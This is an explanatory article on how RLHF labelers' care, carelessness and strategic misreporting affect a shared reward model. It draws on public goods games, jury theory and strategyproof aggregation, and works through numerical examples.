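# Conditional cooperation among human labelers who train a shared reward model

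## How many labelers' judgments become one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The people who judge, paid or unpaid, are called labelers (or annotators, in many papers). A labeler reads a prompt and two answers from a model, then picks the better one. Developers collect many of these comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then use those scores to train the language model that the public uses. Each labeler supplies a small part of the data, and none can see how carefully the others work. A labeler's own care and honesty may depend on what they believe about the others. This is a question about cooperation, which economists have long studied with laboratory games played for money.

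### From one choice to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version November 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect preference comparisons and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

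We can follow a comparison through these steps using one of Lambert's examples. The prompt is "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One answer is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is a formatted plan with a goal, a numbered list for tonight, a set of daily habits and a note about seeing a clinician. Suppose a labeler sees both and picks the plan.

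Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. In early work at Anthropic, labelers rated each pair on an eight-point scale with no tie option, and the researchers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each training record usually contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. It doesn't include how long the labeler looked or whether they read either answer to the end.

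The step from choices to scores rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a labeler picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

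Only the gap between the scores counts. Adding ten to both changes nothing.

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives the plan 1.5 and the single sentence 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The model in effect predicts that 73 labelers in 100 will pick the plan. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picks the plan and 1.31 if the labeler picks the sentence. The push on the gap is one minus that probability, so picking the plan widens the gap with a force of 0.27, while picking the sentence narrows it with a force of 0.73. A mistaken label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore changes the gap more, for that one step, than a correct label that confirms it.

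If 100 labelers judge the same pair, and 73 choose the plan and 27 the sentence, the total penalty is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing the plan is 0.73. The gap is then the logarithm of 73/27, or 0.99. If one of the 73 had chosen the sentence instead, the gap would be 0.94, so one person's judgment changes the result only slightly.

Real datasets seldom have a hundred people label every pair. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says reward models usually assume that each pair has one label from one person, and that this label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. Judgments are therefore pooled across pairs. If labelers tend to prefer headings and lists across thousands of different prompts, the reward model learns to score them highly, even on prompts no labeler saw. The pooled score is not a neutral "human preference". *A Survey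 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a summary of an aggregation rule, which depends on whose comparisons the developer sampled, the assumed model of choice and the penalty function.

In the last step, the language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the labelers. Lambert calls the score a proxy for what developers want, and warns that training too hard against it makes the language model worse, a problem known as over-optimization. Lambert also lists labeler biases that pass easily from preference data into the finished model: a taste for long answers, certain formatting, flattery and a good opening. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimization (DPO). This method depends on labelers just as much, since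 it uses the same pairs.

### What labelers gain from the result

Paid contractors make most of the comparisons used to train the best-known models. Developers usually buy these comparisons through vendors. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth about 500,000 dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and much of the early data discarded for poor quality. Each comparison costs the developer a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Contractors receive a wage or a fee per item. Their pay depends almost not at all on how well the finished model turns out, though they may lose it if they are caught doing bad work.

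Volunteers give judgments without pay. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public site, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Votes of this kind serve mostly to rank models. Visitors get the answers, perhaps some enjoyment, and a share of any public benefit from better models. They face no financial penalty for careless votes, but they can leave when bored more easily than a contractor with a quota can.

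The third group consists of ordinary users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, or who choose between two answers a chatbot shows them. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer instead of comparing two, but some training methods can use such ratings. These people have the most direct interest in a better product because they use it, but they will get the better product even if they never press the button. They also often cannot know what a click does. According to Lambert, some applications train future models on these choices, while others use them only to evaluate models against each other.

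### Why there is seldom a right answer to check against

A photograph of a cat has a correct label, so an employer can check whether a worker supplied it. With the sleep advice, neither answer is false, and which is better depends on whether the reader wanted a reminder or a programme, so there is no correct label. Liu, Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of work from older annotation work in the same way, because people may legitimately prefer different answers and there is typically no true label.

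The answer a labeler prefers may also be incorrect. Lambert points out that it only has to be better than the one beside it. Both answers may be right, or both wrong, and the comparison still carries information about which is clearer, safer or less mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that labelers work under time pressure, with instructions that leave room for interpretation, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

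A program can judge some pairs of answers. If the prompt is a sum, one answer can be correct and the other incorrect. If it asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a program can check the letters. But developers tend to build such pairs automatically, which leaves people to compare the pairs that a program can't judge.

Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that developers can tell very little about any one labeler's effort from how well the finished model turns out, because training mixes the work of many people, the results arrive late, and developers measure them on dozens of scales. A cruder check is to report how often labelers agree with one another. But *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most developers took labelers' reliability for granted and gave no agreement figures in their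 methods sections.

### Carelessness, dishonesty and disagreement

When a comparison has no right answer, three different causes can produce the same recorded choice. For example, three labelers might each have a different reason for picking the long sleep plan over the single sentence, when the developer would have expected them to pick the sentence.

The first labeler carelessly picked the longer answer without really reading either one, which is quick and usually looks defensible. Care here means the effort a labeler spends on reaching a judgment, and it can be expressed as the share of items the labeler actually examines. Picking the longer answer replaces judgment with a simple rule. When many labelers share that rule, it does more harm than flipping a coin, because random errors tend to cancel out and errors from a shared rule do not.

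The second labeler read both answers and thought the sentence better but reported preferring the plan, perhaps because they believed reviewers like long answers or wanted to push the model in some direction. This is dishonest reporting, which also includes false statements about how the labeler worked, such as ticking a box to confirm having read both answers in full when they hadn't.

The third labeler read both responses and sincerely preferred the plan. A developer who wants to know what different people find useful is paying for judgments like this one, which are a fault only to someone who wants a single clean score.

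The three are hard to tell apart from the data alone. Suppose careful readers split 60 to 40 on a set of pairs. A careful labeler with typical tastes sides with the majority on about 60 pairs in 100, and somebody who flips a coin does so on about 50, but luck alone moves either count by five or so. A careful labeler with unusual tastes might side with the majority on only 45, fewer than the coin-flipper. On pairs where 95 readers in 100 agree, the first two labelers would score about 95 and 50 and be easy to distinguish, but a developer learns least about taste from such pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue more generally that varied preferences make it hard to tell whether a labeler is committed to the work. So the "noise" of more than 20 percent that researchers have reported for many preference datasets is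 hard to interpret, since a disputed label may be any of the three.

The distinction matters because beliefs about other people could plausibly affect the first two but have much less to do with the third. A labeler who thinks everyone else clicks at random may stop reading or stop feeling bad about a false report. It is less obvious why that belief would change which sleep advice they like.

### Where human comparisons are still used

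Human labelers no longer supply all of the feedback, and in some areas they no longer supply most of it. In mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on automatic rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contrasts these domains, which have deterministic checks, with open-ended tasks, for which developers have turned to rubrics, or written lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges the answer against each criterion and combines the results into a score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubrics most compelling for qualities that no outside check can decide, such as safety and the quality of an explanation. Developers can also have a language model make the preference comparisons, which is known as AI feedback. Lambert puts the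 cost of one such comparison below a cent.

Human comparisons cost at least a hundred times as much as AI comparisons, but developers still pay for them, partly because the two sources make different errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias and AI feedback has the reverse, so the AI's mistakes are systematic and harder to notice. Academic studies often find that AI comparisons do about as well as human ones, but Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact mix of human and AI data in the newest models is not public. One arrangement in the research literature sends most items to an AI judge and the difficult ones to people, which would leave human labelers with the comparisons that take the most effort to do properly.

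Developers' own documents show that the practice continues. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data in the later stage of training and user interactions among the data sources, and Google (2026) again listed human-preference data in a Gemini training summary from July. Smaller organizations collect comparisons too. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can tune a Gemini model on their own pairs of preferred and rejected answers, for tastes that are hard to define otherwise.

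Rubrics do not remove the dependence on comparisons either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, and the two are often linked. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, one model writes the rubric and another applies it, and both earn a reward when the resulting verdict matches a recorded preference. Where people made those recorded choices, the care they took still affects the result indirectly.

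### The question about cooperation

Suppose the residents of a street collect money for lamps. The lamps are what economists call a public good, because they benefit everyone on the street, including households that gave nothing. Free riders contribute nothing whatever the others do. Conditional cooperators contribute more when others contribute more, or when they expect others to. If every household is willing to pay its share but wrongly believes that the others will not, the street may stay dark even though none of them is a free rider.

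A reward model is somewhat like this. Careful reading takes the labeler time, and everybody who uses the resulting model benefits from any improvement. This raises the question of whether labelers are conditional cooperators, who take less care or report less honestly when they believe that other labelers are careless or dishonest. They might not be, since a contractor may work to a personal standard, or to whatever the checks demand, without considering the other labelers.

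Some labelers have views about their fellow workers. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost 2,000 dollars on the annotation platform Outlier and complained that "people tried to cheat and scam the system". This is only one person's remark, and we can't tell from it whether the belief affected the user's own work. No published study seems to have measured what labelers believe about one another while they produce preference data for a language model. The available evidence comes from public goods games, experiments on lying, and trials with paid annotators and volunteers on other tasks. Each of these differs from preference labeling in what people are paid for, what they can see of the others, and who benefits from their effort.

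## Whether careful labeling is a public good

### What a contribution costs and returns

The laboratory version of the street-lamp problem is the linear public goods game. Each player starts with some money, decides how much of it to put into a common pot, and keeps the rest. Every player then receives the same return on the pot, whatever they put in. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, write the payoff of player i, who starts with z_i and contributes b_i in a group of N, as

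$$\pi_i = (z_i - b_i) + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j$$

The marginal per capita return, α, is what each member gains when one member contributes one more unit. The game poses a cooperation problem when α is below 1, so that a contributor gets back less than they put in, and N times α is above 1, so that the group as a whole gets back more than the contributor put in.

Suppose that 1,000 labelers all use the model they help to train. Careful labeling takes each of them 5 dollars' worth of time, and one labeler's care improves the model by an amount worth 2 cents to every labeler. Then α is 0.02 / 5, or 0.004, and Nα is 4, so both conditions hold. Each labeler's 5 dollars of effort produces 20 dollars of total benefit, and if everyone takes care, each labeler ends up 15 dollars better off than if nobody does.

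The table gives one labeler's payoff in dollars.

| Other labelers who take care | Payoff from taking care | Payoff from not taking care |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.98 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 5.02 | 10.00 |
| 999 | 15.00 | 19.98 |

The labeler does much better when others take care, but in every row skipping the work pays 4.98 dollars more than doing it. A labeler who wants only the highest payoff should therefore skip the work whatever the others do. Economists call this a dominant strategy. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) point out in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* that contributing nothing is dominant in a single round whenever the marginal per capita return is below 1.

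If beliefs about others do change what people contribute in this game, something besides their own payoff must influence them. Gächter (2007) argues in *Conditional Cooperation* that many players are conditional cooperators, and that players in general give far more than self-interest predicts.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups struggle to provide public goods because each member gets so little from their own contribution. Weimann and colleagues express this in terms of α, which can be so small in a large group that a contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone, while costing the giver just as much. They ran the game in groups of 60 and 100 with α as low as 0.02, which is five times the return in the labeling example.

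### Who gains from a labeler's care

The example assumed that the labelers benefit from the better model. Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers come closest to this. Each gets a tiny share of any improvement, but there are millions of users, so the total benefit can easily outweigh the few seconds that a careful rating takes. Visitors to a public arena fit the game less exactly because their votes mostly rank models, though a reliable ranking is still a public good for anyone choosing a model.

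When labelers are paid contractors, their employer gets most of the benefit of careful labeling. Suppose again that 5 dollars of care adds 20 dollars of value, but the company and its customers receive 19.90 of it and the 1,000 labelers share the remaining 10 cents. N times α among the labelers is now 0.02, so the second condition fails by a wide margin, and the labelers as a group would lose if they took care without being paid for it. The problem is therefore between each labeler and the company, which wants care but can't see it, and not among the labelers themselves.

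Economists call this hidden effort, or moral hazard. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyze paid annotation this way. A company offers a contract, and the labeler then chooses how much care to take. In the version by Liu, Cai and colleagues, the labeler's payoff is the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort. It includes no term for the quality of the finished model or for other labelers. Beliefs about co-workers could still matter to such a labeler if pay depended on their answers, as it does under some payment schemes.

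Contractors may also share an interest in the next contract. If a developer drops a vendor because its data is poor, careful labelers lose their work along with careless ones. This shared risk would make careful labeling a small public good among the contractors again, though on a project with hundreds of them, one person's care would seldom decide whether the vendor kept the contract.

So the public goods game describes some labelers well, but it describes the best-paid ones rather badly. In both cases, we need to know how careless labeling affects a reward model, because that determines how much can be gained from labeling carefully.

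### When careless labelers flip coins

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a labeler by a single number, η (the Greek letter eta), which is the probability that the labeler properly judges any given item. On the remaining items the labeler picks an answer at random. If a careful judge would prefer the better answer with probability p, this labeler picks it with probability

$$\eta p + (1-\eta)\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

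If p = 0.8 and all labelers judge half of their items (η = 0.5), the better answer wins 65 percent of the time instead of 80. By the formula, it still wins more often than it loses for any η above zero, so random carelessness alone never reverses the order of two answers.

Careless labeling shrinks the difference between two answers' scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 1.39, and a win rate of 0.65 to a gap of 0.62, less than half as large. The reward model still learns which answer is better but underestimates the difference.

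When labelers are careless, the developer also needs more labels to be confident which answer is better. As a rule of thumb, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from an even split, so halving that distance from 0.30 to 0.15 requires about four times as many labels. The rule slightly understates the increase when preferences are this strong. With five careful labels on a pair, the better answer gets the majority about 94 percent of the time. If labelers judge only half of their items and guess on the rest, it takes 25 labels to do as well, rather than the 20 the rule predicts.

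Experiments with artificial noise agree with the general picture. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports how reward models scored on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 50 percent, as a growing share of their training labels was random. The models scored 80 percent with a quarter of the labels random, 76 percent with half and 72 percent with three quarters. The score fell close to chance, at 53 percent, only when every label was random. Scores fell more on the difficult chat questions, from 68 percent with a quarter of the labels random to 55 percent with three quarters.

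An inattentive labeler may skim every item instead of flipping a coin on half of them. Liu, Cai and colleagues offer a second formula that seems to fit skimming better, in which low care shrinks the score gap the labeler perceives. Halving the gap turns a win rate of 0.8 into 0.67, close to the 0.65 that coin flips produce. But on an obvious comparison, where careful judges agree 99 percent of the time, the skimmer is right 91 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for the coin-flipper. In both cases the errors have no preferred direction, and a developer can overcome them by buying more labels.

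### When careless labelers share a shortcut

Now suppose that careless labelers always pick the longer answer instead of choosing at random, and that the longer answer in this pair is the worse one. The better answer then wins only when a labeler judges the pair (probability η) and prefers it (probability p), so its win rate is ηp. With p = 0.8, the win rate exceeds one half only if η is above 0.625. At η = 0.5, the better answer wins 40 percent of the time, and the reward model learns to score it below the worse one.

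Buying more labels makes this worse, because the extra data makes the developer more confident in the wrong order. The better answer has the majority 32 percent of the time with five labels on the pair, but only 15 percent of the time with 25.

The threshold is 1/(2p), so it rises as the comparison gets closer. If careful judges prefer the better answer only 60 percent of the time, care must stay above 0.83 to keep the order right, and deciding one item in five on length is enough to reverse it. When the longer answer is better, choosing by length exaggerates the difference instead. At p = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the better answer wins 90 percent of the time, and careless labelers look more reliable than careful ones.

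*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction between random errors, which neural networks often tolerate well, and errors with a consistent direction, which ordinary training does not remove. It focuses on labelers whose working conditions and exposure shift their judgments together. In its illustration, the shift moves the probability of a choice from 50 percent to 53 percent, which creates a score gap of only 0.12. That is trivial on one pair, but a reward model trained on thousands of pairs with the same small push toward some feature can learn to reward the feature itself.

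There is good evidence that RLHF pushes models toward longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and in which RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew in the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also warns that a reward model can turn a modest pattern in its training data into a strong preference.

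It is unclear how much of the push toward longer answers comes from carelessness. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, says that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. It adds that a bias toward style is difficult to separate from a genuine preference. Some questions do deserve a long answer, which may be why correcting for length causes problems. In one study cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, two common corrections lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where length mattered and people favored the longer answer.

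### Whether care is worth more when others take it

The linear game assumes that one person's contribution is worth the same however much the others give, which may be false for labels. We can check this using the coin-flip model. The result below is derived from that model, and no one has measured it.

Let N labelers judge the same pair, each with their own level of care, and let every label count equally. Write η̄ for their average care. The expected share of votes for the better answer is above one half by η̄(p − 1/2). If the choices are fairly close to even, chance variation in that share has a variance of about 1/(4N). We can measure the information in the pool by squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second:

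$$I \approx 4N\,\bar{\eta}^2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Information thus grows with the square of average care, and the pool is as informative as Nη̄² fully careful labels. If one of ten labelers judges the pair and the other nine flip coins, average care is 0.1 and the pool is worth a tenth of one careful label. The developer would learn more by discarding the nine random labels. If nine judge the pair and one flips a coin, the pool is worth 8.1 careful labels, and if all ten judge it, 10. Economists would call the labelers' care complementary, because one person's care adds 0.1 when nobody else takes care and 1.9 when everybody else does.

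This link arises because all labelers get equal weight. A developer who knew each labeler's care could give the careful ones more weight. The best weights are proportional to η, and they make the pool equivalent to Ση² fully careful labels. A fully careful labeler then adds exactly one such label, however careful the others are.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found the same contrast for tasks that have correct answers. In their simplest case, a fraction q of workers always answer correctly and the rest guess. With majority voting, the number of answers needed per task to reach a given accuracy grows as 1/q² in the worst case. Fitting a weight to each worker reduces this to 1/q. If one worker in ten is reliable, these factors are 100 and 10.

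Their method doesn't require knowing in advance which workers are reliable. It alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each worker's reliability, giving more weight to workers who agree with the current best estimates. They tried it on color comparisons by 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and it began to beat majority voting at around eight answers per task.

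However, the method estimates each worker's reliability by comparing workers with one another. Karger and colleagues found that it can do no better than majority voting when the crowd is too unreliable or each worker does too few tasks. So the link between one labeler's care and everyone else's disappears completely only if the developer already has the right weights. If the weights have to be estimated from the labels, a careful labeler still depends on others being careful enough for the method to distinguish careful work from careless work.

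The weights often can't be estimated for preference data simply because the dataset doesn't record which annotator made each choice. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports this about the datasets behind existing corrections for length bias. Some research on reward learning does use annotator identifiers to estimate each person's reliability, and a company could keep them for its own data. Without identifiers, every label counts equally and the squared relationship applies.

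### What plentiful data does to the value of care

More information is not worth the same to a developer at every point. Suppose the error in the estimated score gap is 1/(A + Nη̄²), where A stands for what the developer already knew, measured in careful labels. The benefit of a little more care from one labeler is then proportional to

$$\frac{\bar{\eta}}{\left(A+N\bar{\eta}^2\right)^2}$$

The value of one labeler's extra care rises at first as the others take more care, and then falls. The turning point comes when the labels hold a third as much information as the developer had at the start. Beyond it, each labeler's care substitutes for the others'. If A is 30, the turning point is an average care of about 0.32 with 100 labelers and 0.10 with 1,000. More data also lowers the value of everyone's care. At an average care of 0.3, each labeler's extra care is worth only about a tenth as much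 with 1,000 labelers as with 100.

Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources*, analyze this problem for people who supply data to a model they all benefit from. Each contributor chooses how precise to make their data, and more precise data takes more effort. As the group grows, each person relies more on the others and supplies less precise data. If effort rises with the square of precision, each person in a group of 1,000 supplies a hundredth of the precision they would supply alone. The model's error falls to a tenth of what it would be with one contributor, whereas it would fall to a thousandth if everyone supplied data as precise as they would alone. If effort rises in proportion to precision, the error doesn't fall at all, however many people join.

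Unlike players in the linear game, these self-interested contributors do give something. They respond to what they expect from others in the opposite way from conditional cooperators, taking less care when they expect others to be careful and making up some of the shortfall when they expect others to be careless.

The theory of juries gives a similar answer. *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2015) studies voters who can pay for a clue about the right verdict and otherwise vote at random, which leads to the same formula as for labelers. Paying for the clue helps only if the other votes are tied. With six other voters, a tie occurs 31 percent of the time if they all flip coins, but only 1.5 percent of the time if each is right 90 percent of the time. One voter's care is therefore a substitute for the others' care from the start, without the initial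 stretch in which it is a complement. This is because a jury needs only the correct side to win, and the chance of that at first grows in proportion to average care, not with its square. A reward model has to get the sizes of the gaps roughly right as well as their order, so it isn't obvious which calculation suits it better.

In the laboratory, most of Bhattacharya and colleagues' subjects bought more information than the theory predicted, and the temptation to rely on others was fairly weak.

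Shared shortcuts change the jury result. Guha (2016), in *Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, begins with inattentive jurors who guess at random. If attention takes effort equal to a tenth of what a correct verdict is worth to a juror, the probability that each juror is attentive falls from 0.77 on a panel of three to 0.37 on a panel of seven and 0.08 on a panel of fifteen. Guha then supposes that inattentive jurors are wrong more often than right, like labelers who pick the longer answer when it is worse. There can then be two possible outcomes, one with high attention and one with low, and Guha suggests that social norms about slacking decide which one the jurors settle on.

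Even a completely selfish juror's best choice can depend on what they expect the other jurors to do. Suppose that on a panel of seven, attentive jurors are always right and inattentive ones are right only 20 percent of the time. If the other six are all inattentive, they will probably produce a wrong majority that one good vote can't overturn, so the seventh juror's attention raises the probability of a correct verdict by only 0.07. If each of the six is attentive with a probability of three in eight, ties are common and the increase is 0.25. If each is attentive with a probability of nine in ten, the verdict is almost certainly right anyway, and the increase is less than 0.01. If the effort of being attentive is equivalent to 0.1 of a correct verdict, the seventh juror should make that effort when they expect moderate attention from the others, but not when they expect none.

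But unlike a juror, who has a large stake in one verdict, a labeler has a tiny stake in a very large pool. In the example with 1,000 labelers, care cost 5 dollars and returned 2 cents to the labeler who took it. Even if the others' diligence made that care nineteen times as valuable, as in the pool of ten, it would return only 38 cents. The interaction is more likely to matter to a labeler who wants the model to be good and wonders whether the effort is worth making. On learning that the others click at random, such a person might feel no resentment but still stop reading carefully, because the careful answers would be lost among the careless ones. An experimenter who saw only the drop in care couldn't easily tell this from conditional cooperation.

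## When labelers disagree and misreport to steer the model

Labelers who read every answer carefully may still want different models. A labeler may then gain by reporting a preference they don't hold, and how much they gain can depend on what the others report.

### Exaggeration under a mean

Suppose a developer asks three labelers how formal a chatbot should be, accepts any number, and sets the chatbot's formality to the mean of their replies. Ana wants 2, Ben wants 5 and Chloe wants 8. If all three are honest, the mean is 5. If Chloe reports 17 and the others stay honest, the mean is 24/3, or 8, which is what she wants.

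Chloe had to guess what the others would report. In a group of N, a labeler who wants the value t_i gets it by reporting

$$r_i = N t_i - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

where the r_j are the reports they expect from the others. Ben has no reason to lie if he expects honesty, because the honest mean is already 5. But if he expects Chloe to report 17, his best report is −4, which brings the mean back to 5. Ana would report −7 if she expected honesty, and −16 if she expected Chloe's 17. If Chloe sees that coming and thinks Ben will stay honest, she needs 35. With no limit on the numbers, this never settles.

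On a scale from 0 to 10, the reports settle. Ana reports 0, Ben 5 and Chloe 10, and nobody can do better by changing their report. Their exaggerations cancel, so the mean is still 5. If the three had wanted 2, 3 and 10, they would have reported 0, 0 and 10, and the mean would have been 3.3 instead of the 5 that honest reports would give. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite a proof that if everyone wants a different value, all but at most one person end up reporting an end of the scale.

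Students in a laboratory behaved roughly this way. In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018) put 168 students in groups of 21, gave each a position from 0 to 20, and paid them more the closer the group's mean vote came to that position. When the students knew that every position was taken exactly once, 44 percent of votes were at the extreme on the voter's own side and only 9 percent were honest. The figures hardly changed when students lacked this information. Seeing the results of earlier rounds led to more strategic votes.

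Labelers who compare pairs of answers can't enter an exaggerated score, but they can still exaggerate a preference by being too consistent. A labeler who slightly prefers informal answers might honestly choose them 73 times in 100. Choosing them every time makes the preference look much stronger.

### What the median changes and what it costs

If the developer uses the median instead, Chloe gains nothing by reporting 17 rather than 8, because the median of the three reports is 5 either way. She can only change it by reporting less than 5, which moves the result away from what she wants. If each labeler prefers results closer to their own ideal, an honest report serves them at least as well as any other, whatever the others report.

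The median of the labelers' reports ignores how far the minority is from the result. When the labelers want 2, 3 and 10, the median is 3 and the mean, if everyone reports honestly, is 5. The distances between the result and the three ideals add up to 8 under the median and 10 under the mean, so the median looks better. But if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the totals are 50 and 38, and the mean looks better. The median also wastes information when labelers want the same thing and differ only by random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the median requires about 57 percent more reports to match the accuracy of the mean.

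The median is harder to apply when a decision has several parts. In an example from Puppe and Rollmann, three people divide a budget among three projects, and each splits it equally between a different pair. The median for every project is then half the budget, which adds up to 150 percent. Scaling the medians to fit the budget lets people gain by lying again. In another of their examples, a voter who wants a split of 20, 20 and 60 percent gets 12.5, 12.5 and 75 if they report honestly, but gets exactly what they want if they report 35, 35 and 30.

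No participant in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment found the manipulations of this kind available to them. Participants were honest more often under the scaled median than under the mean, and the scaled median produced higher total welfare. But they were honest less often than the theory suggested, even when honesty was a best response, so a rule that removes the gain from lying doesn't guarantee honest reports.

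### Strategyproof training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these ideas to RLHF. Each of k labelers judges a fixed set of n comparisons and values answers by a weighted sum of known features. A labeler may answer honestly or as if they had other weights. A training method is strategyproof if honesty is always at least as good for the labeler:

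$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\hat{\pi}(D_i^{*}, D_{-i})\big)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\hat{\pi}(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})\big)\right]$$

Here π̂ is the trained model and J_i is its value to labeler i, judged by that labeler's true weights. D_i* stands for labeler i's honest labels, D̃_i for labels based on false weights, and D_{−i} for everyone else's labels. The inequality must hold for every D_{−i}, so a labeler under a strategyproof method can ignore the others' labels.

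Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences fail this test. One picks the model with the highest total value to the labelers. In a simple case, Dev cares only about brevity and Eva only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. But if Dev pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity, the reported total for A drops to 1/2 and B wins. The value to Dev then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the value to Eva falls from 1/2 to 0.

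If Eva expects Dev to do this, she can make A win again by reporting twice her real taste for warmth. She would gain nothing by exaggerating if she expected him to be honest, so her only reason to misreport is that she expects him to.

One dishonest labeler can also do great damage under this method, because it counts how strongly each labeler seems to feel, and one extreme claim can outweigh many mild preferences. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, one labeler claims an intense liking for a feature nobody cares about, while all the others mildly like the same answer. The method then picks an answer that is almost worthless to everyone, and the liar gains only a tiny amount.

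Making a method strategyproof can also reduce the total value it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which holds that when there are at least three possible outcomes, the only voting rule that can't be manipulated is to let one fixed person decide. Suppose there are ten labelers, and the one who decides slightly prefers an answer that is worthless to the other nine over one that all nine love. If an answer is worth at most 1 to each labeler, the rule achieves a total value of 1 when nearly 10 was possible.

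Their own algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by relying on more assumptions about the problem. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that best explains a labeler's choices.) The algorithm estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and picks the model that does best in the worst case across all the values those medians could have within the margins.

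The main extra assumption is that a model can raise or lower each feature independently of the rest. The best model then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, so labelers in effect decide each feature by majority vote. A labeler gains nothing by exaggerating a like or dislike, and lying about its direction can only move the result away from what they want. But real features are often linked. For example, a model can't give very short answers that also contain many worked examples.

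Because the algorithm has to estimate the weights, it is only approximately strategyproof. The most a labeler can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features, and it also depends on how well the labeler's comparisons cover the possible models. Four times as many comparisons per labeler halve this limit. With honest labelers, the trained model falls short of the best one by at most an amount on the order of

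$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. If a developer doubles the number of labelers, each must judge four times as many pairs to keep the second term steady, so the total number of judgments rises eightfold. The algorithm also requires annotator identifiers, which many preference datasets lack.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more optimistic about ordinary RLHF with pooled labels. They show that it becomes strategyproof if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model later faces. Each label is then a vote that doesn't record how strongly the labeler feels, so labelers can't exaggerate their preferences. If every labeler also has the same share of the votes on every question, the result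 is equivalent to picking a labeler at random for each question and following their choice. But this assumes that the finished model picks each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would, so it doesn't apply if a developer trains the model to always give the highest-scoring answer.

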